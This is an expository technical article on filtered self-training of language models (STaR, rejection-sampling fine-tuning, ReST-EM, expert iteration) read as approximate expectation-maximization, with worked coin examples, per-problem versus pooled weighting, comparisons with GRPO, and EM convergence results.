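# What EM theory predicts for self-training on filtered successful samples

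## Filtered self-training and the EM algorithm

Filtered self-training is a way to improve a language model using text the model wrote. A developer takes a set of problems with checkable answers, samples the model's attempts at each one, discards those that fail the check, and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the rest. The fine-tuned model then writes the next batch of attempts. Expectation-maximization, or EM, is a much older statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Several research groups have interpreted filtered self-training as an approximate form of EM.

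### One round of the loop

Suppose a training set contains this word problem: "A bakery fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls remain?" The answer key lists 25.

The developer gives the model the question and samples four attempts. The sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ. Each consists of a rationale, which is the text between the question and the final answer, followed by the answer. In the first attempt, the model computes 6 × 14 = 84 and 84 − 59 = 25. In the second, it miscalculates the product as 74 and answers 15. In the third, it splits the product into 60 + 24 = 84 and again reaches 25. In the fourth, it adds 59 instead of subtracting it and answers 143.

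A short program, the filter, compares the final number in each attempt with 25 and ignores the rationale. The first and third attempts pass. The developer adds them to a new training set, does the same for every other problem, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the accepted text given the question. The next round begins with fresh samples from the new model.

The question is x, the rationale is z, the correct final answer is y and the model's parameters are θ. P(z, y | x; θ) is the probability that the model, given the question, writes that rationale followed by that answer. Fine-tuning adjusts θ to maximize the sum of log P(z, y | x; θ) over the accepted attempts. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of each attempt is a sum over its tokens, and fine-tuning is ordinary next-token training on the accepted attempts.

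Lower-case p(x) is the success probability, the chance that one sample from the current model on problem x passes the filter. Two passes out of four suggest a p(x) near 0.5 for the bakery problem, but four samples are weak evidence, because a model with p(x) = 0.2 would still get two or more passes about 18% of the time.

### The named versions and where developers use them

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates attempts from the question alone, usually many per problem, and in its original form samples, filters and trains only once. In a typical setup, *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) samples 100 attempts per question, removes duplicates, checks the answers, and trains the original pre-trained model on the attempts that pass.

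The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) makes one attempt per problem, retries the failures with the correct answer in the prompt, and then trains on the successful retries as if the prompt had not included the answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from about ten worked examples and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After training with this loop, the model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

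*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, which samples many attempts per problem without hints. It runs for several rounds, each time fine-tuning the original base model rather than the latest one.

Expert iteration, the oldest of the four, uses a search procedure to find better outputs than the model produces on its own, then trains the model to imitate them. The 2017 version used tree search, but in automated theorem proving the name now also covers simpler loops. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), for example, the model writes four simplifications of each mathematical proof. The shortest one that a proof checker accepts goes into the training set if it is at least 20% shorter than the proof it started from.

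Loops of this kind are now routine in industry. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training language-model agents. Its agents repair software, and an attempt passes the filter when its patch passes the tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a model partway through its training and kept only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using rejection sampling for logical-reasoning data and, together with reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts as it makes them), for coding and agent data. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from early reinforcement-learning runs back into the fine-tuning set.

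*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) gives the most detailed recent recipe, for a vision-language model used in robots and other physical-world agents. The developers sampled four attempts per query and kept those with a correct answer and reasoning that a second language model approved. They favoured queries on which the accepted attempts agreed with one another. This left about a million examples. They then returned to the pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on those examples alongside other data, and stopped after one cycle, which they found sufficient.

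That last detail matters for the comparison with EM, which is iterative. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes only one filtering pass, between two stages of reinforcement learning. Developers of theorem provers do run repeated rounds. *OptProver* (2026) reports gains over several rounds of expert iteration, with the largest in the first. Predictions about what happens after many rounds therefore apply more directly to theorem provers like this one, and to academic experiments, than to a pipeline that filters once.

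### EM with two coins

A latent variable is a quantity that influences the data but does not appear in it. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin gave EM its name and a general form in 1977. They noted that others had already proposed the method many times for special cases. One earlier version was a gene-counting technique for estimating how common each variant of a gene is in a population.

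Do and Batzoglou (2008) explain the method with coins in *What is the expectation maximization algorithm?*, a primer for biologists. The version below uses different numbers, chosen so the arithmetic can be done by hand.

Someone has two coins, A and B, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. They pick one at random, toss it five times, record the number of heads and put the coin back. They do this four times and get 4, 4, 2 and 1 heads, but never record which coin they used, so the coin is the latent variable. If we knew which coin produced each set, we could estimate the biases by counting heads. We could also easily work out which coin probably produced each set if we knew the biases, but we know neither, and finding either one seems to require the other.

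EM breaks the circle with a guess. Say that A lands heads with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

The **E-step** (expectation) uses the guess to infer which coin produced each set. If a set has 4 heads and 1 tail, coin A would produce that sequence with probability (2/3)⁴ × 1/3 = 16/243, and coin B with probability (1/3)⁴ × 2/3 = 2/243. Both coins were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the set came from A is 16/(16 + 2) = 8/9. This is a posterior probability, the probability of a hidden value given the observed data. The E-step then divides each set's heads between the coins in proportion to their posteriors.

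| Heads, tails | Posterior for A | Posterior for B | Heads credited to A | Heads credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 32/9 | 4/9 |
| 4, 1 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 32/9 | 4/9 |
| 2, 3 | 3/9 | 6/9 | 6/9 | 12/9 |
| 1, 4 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| Total | 20/9 | 16/9 | 71/9 | 28/9 |

The **M-step** (maximization) re-estimates the biases as if these fractional counts were real ones. Coin A has credit for 20/9 sets of five tosses, or 100/9 tosses, and 71/9 of those were heads, so its new bias is 71/100 = 0.71. Coin B has 28/9 heads in 80/9 tosses, so its new bias is 0.35.

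The new biases make the data about 8% more probable than the starting guess did, raising the natural logarithm of the probability of all four sequences from −13.589 to −13.516. A second E-step would start from 0.71 and 0.35 and shift the posteriors a little. For instance, the probability that the ambiguous third set came from coin A would drop from 0.33 to 0.27.

### The general form

Let y be the observed data, z the latent variable and θ the parameters. In the coin example, y is the record of tosses, z is the choice of coin and θ is the pair of biases. Many problems also have a given input x that the model does not predict; the coin example has none. EM is designed to increase the log-likelihood, log P(y | x; θ), which is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Computing it requires summing P(z, y | x; θ) over every possible z and then taking the logarithm,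 and this sum inside the logarithm makes direct maximization awkward.

EM gets around it with an auxiliary distribution q(z), which can be any distribution over the hidden values. Define

L(q, θ) = Σ_z q(z) log [ P(z, y | x; θ) / q(z) ].

Also needed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ r) = Σ_z q(z) log [ q(z) / r(z) ].

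It is never negative, and it equals zero only when q and r are identical. Swapping q and r generally changes the value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

Now split the joint probability into two factors, P(z, y | x; θ) = P(z | x, y; θ) × P(y | x; θ), and substitute this into L. The second factor does not depend on z, so its logarithm comes out of the sum whole. What remains is minus a KL divergence. Rearranging gives

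log P(y | x; θ) = L(q, θ) + KL( q(z) ‖ P(z | x, y; θ) ).

So the log-likelihood equals L plus the divergence between q and the true posterior. Since this divergence cannot be negative, L is a lower bound on the log-likelihood for any q.

The E-step holds θ fixed and chooses q to maximize the bound L. The log-likelihood does not depend on q, so L is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q is the posterior. The bound then equals the log-likelihood. The M-step holds q fixed and chooses θ to raise the bound. The only part of L that depends on θ is the average of log P(z, y | x; θ) with z drawn from q, so the M-step is an ordinary fit on data with the missing part filled in. Because the bound equaled the log-likelihood before the M-step and can never exceed it, the log-likelihood must rise by at least as much as the bound does.

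In the coin example, the bound and the log-likelihood both equal −13.589 after the E-step. The M-step raises the bound to −13.535 and the log-likelihood to −13.516. The difference of 0.019 is the KL divergence between the old posteriors, which the M-step used, and the posteriors under the new biases. The next E-step removes this difference. The convergence theorems for EM address where the algorithm eventually ends up.

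### When the E-step has to rely on samples

With two coins, the E-step adds up two terms per set of tosses. If z is a rationale, the sum runs over every text the model could write, so it can't be computed. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* and add that the M-step has no exact solution either, so in practice gradient-based training takes its place.

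The usual way to handle a difficult E-step is to sample a limited number of values of z and treat them as observed data. This version of EM is called stochastic EM. Ideally the samples come from the posterior, but sampling from it is also hard for language models, so Lee and colleagues draw one sample per problem from a substitute distribution.

A stochastic version of the coin example samples one coin for each set from the posterior probabilities in the table, then counts heads as if those picks were correct. The most likely outcome is A, A, B, B, which has probability 47% and gives biases of 0.80 and 0.30. The outcome A, A, A, B has probability 23% and gives 0.67 and 0.20. Drawing many coins per set and pooling the counts would bring the estimates towards the exact values of 0.71 and 0.35.

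With one draw per set, the log-likelihood is no longer guaranteed to improve steadily. The first outcome raises it from −13.589 to −13.580, far less than the exact step did. The second lowers it to −13.880, so after a full round the estimates fit the data worse than the initial guess did.

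## Which objective the loop climbs

With two coins, a short calculation gives the posterior. That calculation is intractable for rationales, but filtering makes it unnecessary because the attempts that remain after a developer discards the failures are samples from the posterior. Filtering therefore matches EM closely on a single problem, but across a training set the match depends on how much weight each problem gets. Published methods weight problems differently, and their descriptions sometimes omit the weighting.

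### Accepted attempts are posterior samples

Take one problem x whose answer key lists y. The success probability is the total probability of all the rationales that end in the right answer:

p(x) = Σ_z P(z, y | x; θ) = P(y | x; θ).

So log p(x) is the log-likelihood of the listed answer, which is the quantity EM tries to increase. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted attempt contains a particular rationale z:

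P(z | accepted, x; θ) = P(z, y | x; θ) / p(x) = P(z | x, y; θ).

The right-hand side is the posterior over rationales. In the bakery problem, suppose the model reaches 25 with probability 0.3 by multiplying 6 × 14 directly, reaches it with probability 0.2 by splitting the product, and otherwise gets a wrong answer. Then p(x) is 0.5, so the posterior is 0.6 for the direct method and 0.4 for the split. A developer who keeps every attempt ending in 25 gets the two methods in a ratio of about 3 to 2, without computing any probabilities.

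The M-step maximizes the average of log P(z, y | x; θ) over the posterior, and fine-tuning on accepted attempts maximizes a sample estimate of that average. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives the same Bayes'-rule update for sequences of decisions that end in success or failure. Each action's new probability in a given situation is the fraction of successful runs from that situation that take the action.

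The gradient shows what fine-tuning does to p(x). The score of an attempt is the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely fastest. Since ∇P = P ∇ log P,

∇ log p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x) = Σ_z [ P(z, y | x; θ) / p(x) ] ∇ log P(z, y | x; θ).

The term in square brackets is the posterior again. The gradient of log p(x) is therefore the average score over successful attempts, denoted g(x). Davis and Recht (2025) give this derivation in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Tajwar and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity as a theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

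Multiplying both sides by p(x) gives ∇p(x) = p(x) g(x). This is the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward when a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates it by multiplying each attempt's score by its reward and averaging over all attempts, including the failures. On a single problem, ∇ log p(x) and ∇p(x) point the same way and differ only in length. With several problems in the training set, those lengths determine how much influence each problem has.

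### One pile of data or one vote per problem

The simplest way to build a fine-tuning set is to put every accepted attempt into one file. If each problem gets the same number of samples, its share of the file is proportional to its p(x). Write J for the average of p(x) over all problems. The average score over the file is then

Σ_x p(x) g(x) / Σ_x p(x) = ∇J / J = ∇ log J.

So pooling climbs the log of the average success probability J. Its first step points along the policy gradient, because ∇ log J and ∇J have the same direction.

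The alternative is to average the scores within each problem first and then across problems. That gives the average of g(x), which is the gradient of the average of log p(x) rather than of the log of the average p(x). *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) notes that reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of the success probabilities, while maximum likelihood maximizes their product. Unlike the sum, the product is always near zero when the success probability on any one problem is near zero.

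Suppose one problem has p = 0.9, another has p = 0.1, and the developer samples 100 attempts at each. About 90 attempts pass on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. In a pooled file, 90% of the data comes from the easy problem. If the two problems have equal weight instead, each accepted attempt on the hard problem counts nine times as much as one on the easy problem.

An idealised tabular model can set the probability of every output on every problem independently, so it could fit both sets of attempts perfectly and the weights would make no difference. Real models use the same parameters for every problem. The following calculation is illustrative, not a published result, and assumes unlimited samples and a perfect refit. Suppose the model responds to both problems in the same way, and its only parameter is the probability a of using method A rather than method B. Method A always solves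 the easy problem and never the hard one, while B does the reverse. At a = 0.9, the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In the pooled file, 90% of the accepted attempts use method A, so the refit leaves a at 0.9. The average success probability is 0.5 for every value of a, so pooling can't raise it. With equal weights, the refit moves a to 0.5, and the average of log p(x) rises from −1.20 to −0.69.

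If method B instead works on the hard problem only half the time, and a starts at 0.8, the success probabilities are 0.8 on the easy problem and 0.1 on the hard one. Pooling doubles the odds of method A every round, from 4:1 to 8:1 to 16:1. Average success rises from 0.45 towards 0.5, while success on the hard problem falls towards zero. Equal weighting again moves a to 0.5. This raises the hard problem's success probability to 0.25 but lowers the easy one's to 0.5, so the average drops to 0.375. Both loops improve their own objective, but a developer who tracks only average accuracy would conclude that equal weighting had failed.

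### Where the published methods fall

Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, presents a method called EM Policy Gradient, which is pooled by construction. Xu starts from the expected reward J, averaged over queries as well as over rationales and answers, and applies the EM bound to log J. For any distribution q over complete trajectories τ, each consisting of a query, a rationale and an answer,

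log J(θ) ≥ Σ_τ q(τ) log [ P(τ; θ) R(τ) / q(τ) ],

where R(τ) is the reward. The E-step makes the two sides equal by setting q(τ) = P(τ; θ) R(τ) / J(θ). The M-step holds q fixed and maximizes the average of log P(τ; θ). Because one constant, J(θ), normalizes the whole collection, queries with more successes get a larger share of q.

Xu also works out how this differs from a policy gradient after the first step. Fine-tuning takes many steps on attempts generated by an older version of the model. A policy-gradient method corrects for this by multiplying each attempt's contribution by an importance weight, which is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. At the first step the two models are the same, so every weight equals 1, but later the weights differ. EM Policy Gradient omits the weights, as an M-step does, because its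 target is a fixed set of attempts.

The practical algorithm matches EM less closely. It rescales the rewards within each small batch and subtracts the batch average, so failed attempts get negative weights. This barely affects the expected direction of the first step, because the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own attempts. But q is a probability distribution and cannot be negative, so later steps on the same batch no longer fit the model to a posterior.

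Lee and colleagues derive filtered EM problem by problem. Sampling one rationale from each problem's posterior would give every problem equal weight. They instead sample from a substitute distribution, which can produce wrong answers, and set the update to zero for those. With rejection sampling, the model tries up to M times and stops at the first success, so a problem with a single-attempt success rate of p(x) contributes with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))^M. At M = 1 this is p(x), and the expected update is the pooled one. At M = 10, a problem with p = 0.1 contributes 65% of the time and one with p = 0.9 almost always. Their rejection-sampling runs used M = 1, so they followed the pooled objective despite the per-problem derivation. They also connect the method to reinforcement learning by showing that the reward-weighted fine-tuning objective is, up to a constant, a lower bound on expected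 reward.

STaR is harder to classify. It uses greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, so each problem yields one attempt and at most one accepted rationale. Without the hinted retries, a problem gets a weight of one if that attempt succeeds and zero if it fails, and its p(x) has no further effect. The retries add one rationale for many of the failed problems, which brings the weighting close to equal weight for each problem. But these rationales come from a prompt containing the answer, not from the posterior.

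ReST-EM falls between the two objectives. Singh and colleagues derive a bound on the log-probability of success for each problem separately, but their training loss averages over all the samples, so it pools them. To stop easy problems from dominating, they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. They sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH (competition mathematics) and 64 for each in APPS (programming). With 32 samples, problems with p(x) above roughly 0.31 tend to reach the cap and count equally. Below that level, a problem's share is still proportional to p(x), so a problem with p(x) = 0.1 would count ten times as much as one with p(x) = 0.01. Our two problems would supply ten solutions and about three, so the easy one would make up roughly three-quarters of their data instead of 90%.

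### From relative payoffs to GRPO

The link between EM and reward long predates language-model reasoning. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton described in 1989. The rule does not follow a gradient and can change its parameters by large amounts in one update. By mapping it onto a form of EM, they showed conditions under which it still increases the mean return.

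*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) extended this framework to robot arms. Its method, reward-weighted regression, records the robot's states and the motor commands it tried, then fits a controller to those commands, giving more weight to the ones that earned more reward. This turns reinforcement learning into weighted curve fitting. With this method, a simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training. Peters and Schaal divided each weight by the total over all samples from all states, so the objective is pooled. Filtered fine-tuning on a single file is the same procedure with weights of 0 and 1.

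Davis and Recht show that each of the newer algorithms climbs the average over problems of h(p(x)), where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p. For rejection sampling, h(p) is close to log p if the algorithm makes a fixed number of attempts at each problem and averages the scores over the correct answers. It is exactly log p if the algorithm instead keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers.

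Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models. It samples a group of attempts at one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies ∇p(x) by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore climbs the arcsine of the square root of p, apart from a constant factor and the effects of small groups. The derivative of h gives the weight that each method puts on ∇p(x):

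| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling, averaged within each problem | log p | 1.1 | 10 | 100 |

GRPO gives the same weight to a problem the model solves 90% of the time as to one it solves 10% of the time. The logarithm gives the harder problem nine times as much weight as the easier one. Developers often run rejection-sampling fine-tuning with all the accepted attempts in one file, which the last row does not describe. Pooling the attempts removes the averaging within each problem, so the first step has the same relative weights as the REINFORCE row.

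### How well the analogy holds

The match with EM is exact when the samples come from the model's own distribution, the refit finds the best parameters, and the filter accepts one known answer. Actual loops relax all three conditions.

Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each position. The accepted solutions were therefore posterior samples for a sharpened version of the model, but fine-tuning adjusted the original model. STaR decodes greedily, so it always returns the same attempt and does not sample the posterior.

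The refit is also partial. An exact M-step would reach the same optimum from any starting point, but the result of a short fine-tuning run depends on where it starts. STaR, like ReST-EM, restarts from the original pre-trained model in every round to limit overfitting. The new model may therefore fit the accepted attempts no better than the model that generated them, and EM guarantees steady improvement only if it fits them better.

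A mathematics problem usually has one listed answer, and p(x) is the probability of that answer. A programming task has no single answer, because many different programs pass the same tests. Singh and colleagues therefore introduce a yes-or-no variable O for success and maximize the probability that O = 1. The algebra is the same. But the coin tosses were real data, whereas O = 1 is an outcome the developer wants and treats as if it had been observed.

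Zelikman and colleagues instead derived STaR from expected reward, although they noted that the model first samples a hidden rationale and then an answer. For each attempt, the expected-reward gradient multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 otherwise, which filters out incorrect attempts. They described STaR as an approximation to this policy gradient because it uses greedy decoding and takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Greedy decoding reduces the noise in the estimate but may bias which rationales the model explores.

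The policy-gradient and EM readings hardly differ for a loop that takes one small step and then draws new samples, apart from the weights on the problems. They differ more when a developer fine-tunes for a long time on a fixed file. In the policy-gradient reading, the repeated steps introduce error that importance weights ought to correct, whereas in EM they are progress towards the optimum of the M-step. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM train on fixed samples towards that optimum, so EM describes them more naturally, although the objective they climb may be the pooled one.

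### Is the logarithm the right choice?

Davis and Recht doubt that the logarithm is special. In their view, the average of log p(x) can't naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood unless each question has a single correct answer. They see no reason to prefer any h to the identity, which gives plain average accuracy. With only one question, every increasing h leads to the same problem. If the model is flexible enough to answer everything correctly, every h has the same optimum, although the path to it may differ. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

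Part of the objection depends on what counts as an answer. Davis and Recht treat the whole response as the answer, so a mathematics problem has many correct answers. If we instead treat the rationale as a latent variable, all the responses that end in 25 share one answer, and log p(x) is an ordinary log-likelihood. The objection still applies in full to code and other tasks where different final outputs can pass.

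Tajwar and colleagues argue for likelihood. A classifier that sorts images also has a probability of being right on each input, they point out, and the standard way to train one is to maximize the log of that probability. Reinforcement learning took over for reasoning tasks only because developers could not differentiate through the sampling of a rationale. They then show what this substitution loses, using the series

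log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

Keeping only the first term leaves p − 1, whose gradient is the policy gradient. This is a good approximation for an easy problem. At p = 0.9, the first term is −0.100 and the full series is −0.105. At p = 0.1, they are −0.9 and −2.30, so expected reward greatly understates how much progress on a hard problem would raise the likelihood.

Their method, MaxRL, divides the summed scores of the successful attempts by the number of successes, while REINFORCE divides by the number of attempts. They first tested it on image classification, where they could also compute the true likelihood gradient. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary likelihood training, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy. They also trained a small model on a million mazes, where MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did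 better than RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, with 128. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained with MaxRL improved more slowly at first than the versions trained with RLOO and GRPO, but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data. With two Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

These experiments address the practical doubt better than the conceptual one. Each image has one correct label, so Davis and Recht would accept the likelihood reading of the image test. The mazes are more informative because a maze can have several valid paths, and the logarithm still did better there. This is evidence that extra weight on hard problems helps, whether or not we call the objective a likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues drew new attempts from the current model throughout training, so the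 same weights may have a different effect in a loop that fine-tunes for a long time on one batch of old attempts.

Older results on semantic parsing, the task of translating ordinary language into a program, are mixed. In *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (2018), models trained with maximum likelihood learned faster but ended up performing worse than models trained on expected reward. In initial experiments for *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021), reinforcement learning had trouble converging, while maximum likelihood did not.

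Xu's pooled method also performs about as well as GRPO, which gives relatively more weight to the hardest problems. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it scored 88.8% on GSM8K against 86.7% for GRPO, and 74.2% against 73.0% on a harder mathematics set. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored slightly higher on the harder set, 81.6% against 80.8%. The two algorithms also differ in their use of importance weights and in how they limit the size of each update, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the objective.

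## What the convergence results guarantee

EM theory guarantees that an idealised loop never decreases its own objective. That objective is log J, the log of the average success probability, when the loop pools its accepted attempts, and the average of log p(x) when it weights problems equally. Other theorems describe where the loop can converge and how many rounds it takes. All of these results rest on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

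### A climb that never reverses

The basic guarantee is monotone ascent, meaning that the expected reward J never falls from one round to the next. It follows from the bound L(q, θ), and Xu proves it under two premises. The E-step must set q to the exact posterior under the current model, and the M-step must choose parameters that do not lower the bound, though they need not maximize it.

A real loop draws only a limited number of samples from the posterior, so its E-step is inexact, which is how one of the sampled coin assignments lowered the log-likelihood. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model, which may violate the other premise. Xu presents the theorem as a description of the idealised procedure for similar reasons.

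Even when both premises hold, the guarantee applies only to the training objective as a whole. Under pooling, J can rise while success on one problem falls towards zero, as in the earlier example with methods A and B. Under equal weighting, the sum of log p(x) never falls and no single term can exceed zero, so no p(x) can drop below the product of all the starting values. If the training set has two problems that start at 0.9 and 0.1, neither can fall below 0.09. This lower bound shrinks quickly as the training set grows. With ten problems that all start at 0.5, it is about 0.001. The guarantee gives no lower bound for problems outside the training set.

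### Where the climb can stop

A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so a sequence that never falls must level off somewhere, though not necessarily near the maximum. Wu (1983), in *On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm*, examined whether EM finds a local maximum or merely a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. Nomakuchi restates the main theorem with three premises:

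- The parameters stay inside a compact (closed and bounded) region.
- The update is a closed map, a form of continuity, everywhere outside a set of solutions.
- The likelihood strictly rises whenever the current parameters are outside that set.

Every limit point of the sequence is then a point that a further M-step cannot improve, and if it lies inside the parameter region, it is stationary. Wu proves convergence to the unique maximum only when the likelihood has a single peak and meets a differentiability condition. Nobody has shown that the likelihood of a large neural network has a single peak. *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* notes that, in general, stationary points may be far from any maximum.

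Gunawardana and Byrne (2005), in *Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures*, give an example in which EM stays at the point of lowest likelihood. Someone tosses a coin twice and records only that the two results matched. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the likelihood of a match is θ² + (1 − θ)². It is highest at θ = 0 and θ = 1, where a match is certain, and lowest at θ = 0.5. We can also read this as a filtered self-training loop in which a model with one parameter generates two symbols and the filter accepts matching pairs.

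The EM update replaces θ with θ² / (θ² + (1 − θ)²), which squares the odds of heads. Starting from θ = 0.3, one round moves θ to 0.155 and raises the probability of a match from 0.58 to 0.74. Later rounds move θ towards zero. At θ = 0.5 the odds are 1:1, so squaring them leaves θ unchanged. Half of the accepted pairs are then two heads and half are two tails, and the single θ that best fits this mixture is 0.5.

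Random sampling would keep the loop from staying stuck. If six of ten accepted pairs happened to be heads, the refit would move θ to 0.6, and later rounds would tend to push it further from 0.5. The loop can get stuck only because one parameter controls both symbols. A tabular model would never get stuck, because it could give each matching pair a probability of one half and pass every time.

The compactness premise also fits language models poorly. They convert unbounded scores into probabilities, and no finite score gives a token a probability of exactly one. A loop that kept approaching perfect success would push the scores towards infinity. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) lists this as one way parameters can fail to converge even when the likelihood converges. Parameters that stay bounded can also cycle or have a continuum of limit points. For a developer,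 these failures are less serious than stopping at a poor stationary point, since the success probability matters more than whether the weights settle.

### Partial steps

Fine-tuning runs are usually too short to complete an M-step. Neal and Hinton (1998) showed in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that incomplete steps can still work. Both steps increase the same function, the bound L(q, θ), so any change to q or θ that raises L is progress. This justifies an incremental version of EM that updates the distribution for only one hidden variable at a time. In their test on a mixture model, the incremental version converged faster than standard EM. The equivalent in filtered self-training would be to draw new attempts for, say, a tenth of the problems each round and reuse the old accepted attempts for the rest.

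Neal and Hinton proved that incremental EM never lowers L and that a local maximum of L is also a local maximum of the likelihood. Gunawardana and Byrne point out that these results don't imply that the algorithm reaches such a point. They prove that incremental EM converges to stationary points under the added assumption that each M-step has a unique maximizer. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings of the weights produce identical outputs.

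The log-likelihood can also fall in a round that raises L. It equals L plus the KL divergence between q and the current posterior, and that divergence is no longer zero when some of the attempts are old. Suppose a round raises L from −10.0 to −9.8 while the divergence shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The log-likelihood then falls from −9.5 to −9.7.

Incremental EM eventually updates every part of q, but a permanent restriction on the E-step can leave EM stuck at a worse θ than it started with. Gunawardana and Byrne return to the coin example and require the share of double heads among the matching pairs to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. From θ = 0.3, the nearest permitted share is 0.4, so θ moves to 0.4 and stays there. The probability of a match falls from 0.58 to 0.52, and 0.4 is not a stationary point of the likelihood. Gunawardana and Byrne also show that variational EM, which restricts q to a convenient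 family of distributions, reaches stationary points of the likelihood only in degenerate cases.

In filtered self-training, low-temperature sampling over-represents likely rationales, and a second filter may favour a particular style. These distortions differ from the restrictions that Gunawardana and Byrne analysed, but they also keep q away from the posterior in every round. The theory of partial steps therefore gives more support to a short fine-tuning run from the current model than to a long one on a biased sample.

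### How much one round gains

Classical EM theory does not predict the size of the improvement. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives an exact expression for it when the method imitates successful attempts. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Success conditioning is the Bayes'-rule update from the previous section, which sets each action's probability in a state to its share of the successful attempts that pass through that state.

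Russo's main example has no states, just two options. One succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the initial policy picks each half the time, for an overall success rate of 0.5. Among the successes, the better option accounts for 0.5 × 0.505 / 0.5 = 0.505. The new policy therefore picks it 50.5% of the time, and its success rate is

0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005.

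The gain is 0.00005, or 1% of the 0.005 available from always picking the better option. The worse option succeeds almost as often, so a success is only weak evidence of which option produced it.

Russo measures this with a quantity called action-influence. Let Q(a) be the chance of success after taking action a, and let V be the average of Q under the current policy. Action-influence is the variance of Q divided by V². In the example, it is 0.005² / 0.5² = 0.0001.

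The chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, and the relative improvement in success rate also equal this value exactly. By Bayes' rule, the update multiplies each action's probability by Q(a) / V. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between this ratio and 1 under the old policy, which equals the variance of Q divided by V². The new policy's average of Q is the old policy's average of Q² / V, so the relative improvement is the old policy's average of Q² divided by V², minus 1, which is also the variance divided by V². In the example, the success rate rises by 0.0001 of its starting value, or 0.01%.

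With several states, the identity holds at each state if we measure improvement as the gain from changing the policy at that state and following the old policy afterwards. The gain from changing the policy at every state is at least as large, so exact success conditioning cannot lower the chance of success from any state.

Russo also proves that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods maximize an estimate of the improvement while limiting how far the policy moves, because the estimate becomes unreliable far from the old policy. Here the limit is on the chi-squared divergence, with each state weighted by how often successful attempts visit it. The limit equals the action-influence summed with the same weights. In most trust-region methods a developer sets the limit, but here the old policy's behaviour determines it. The policy therefore moves very little when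 the choice of action hardly affects success. A developer can measure that movement by comparing the two models on the successful attempts already collected.

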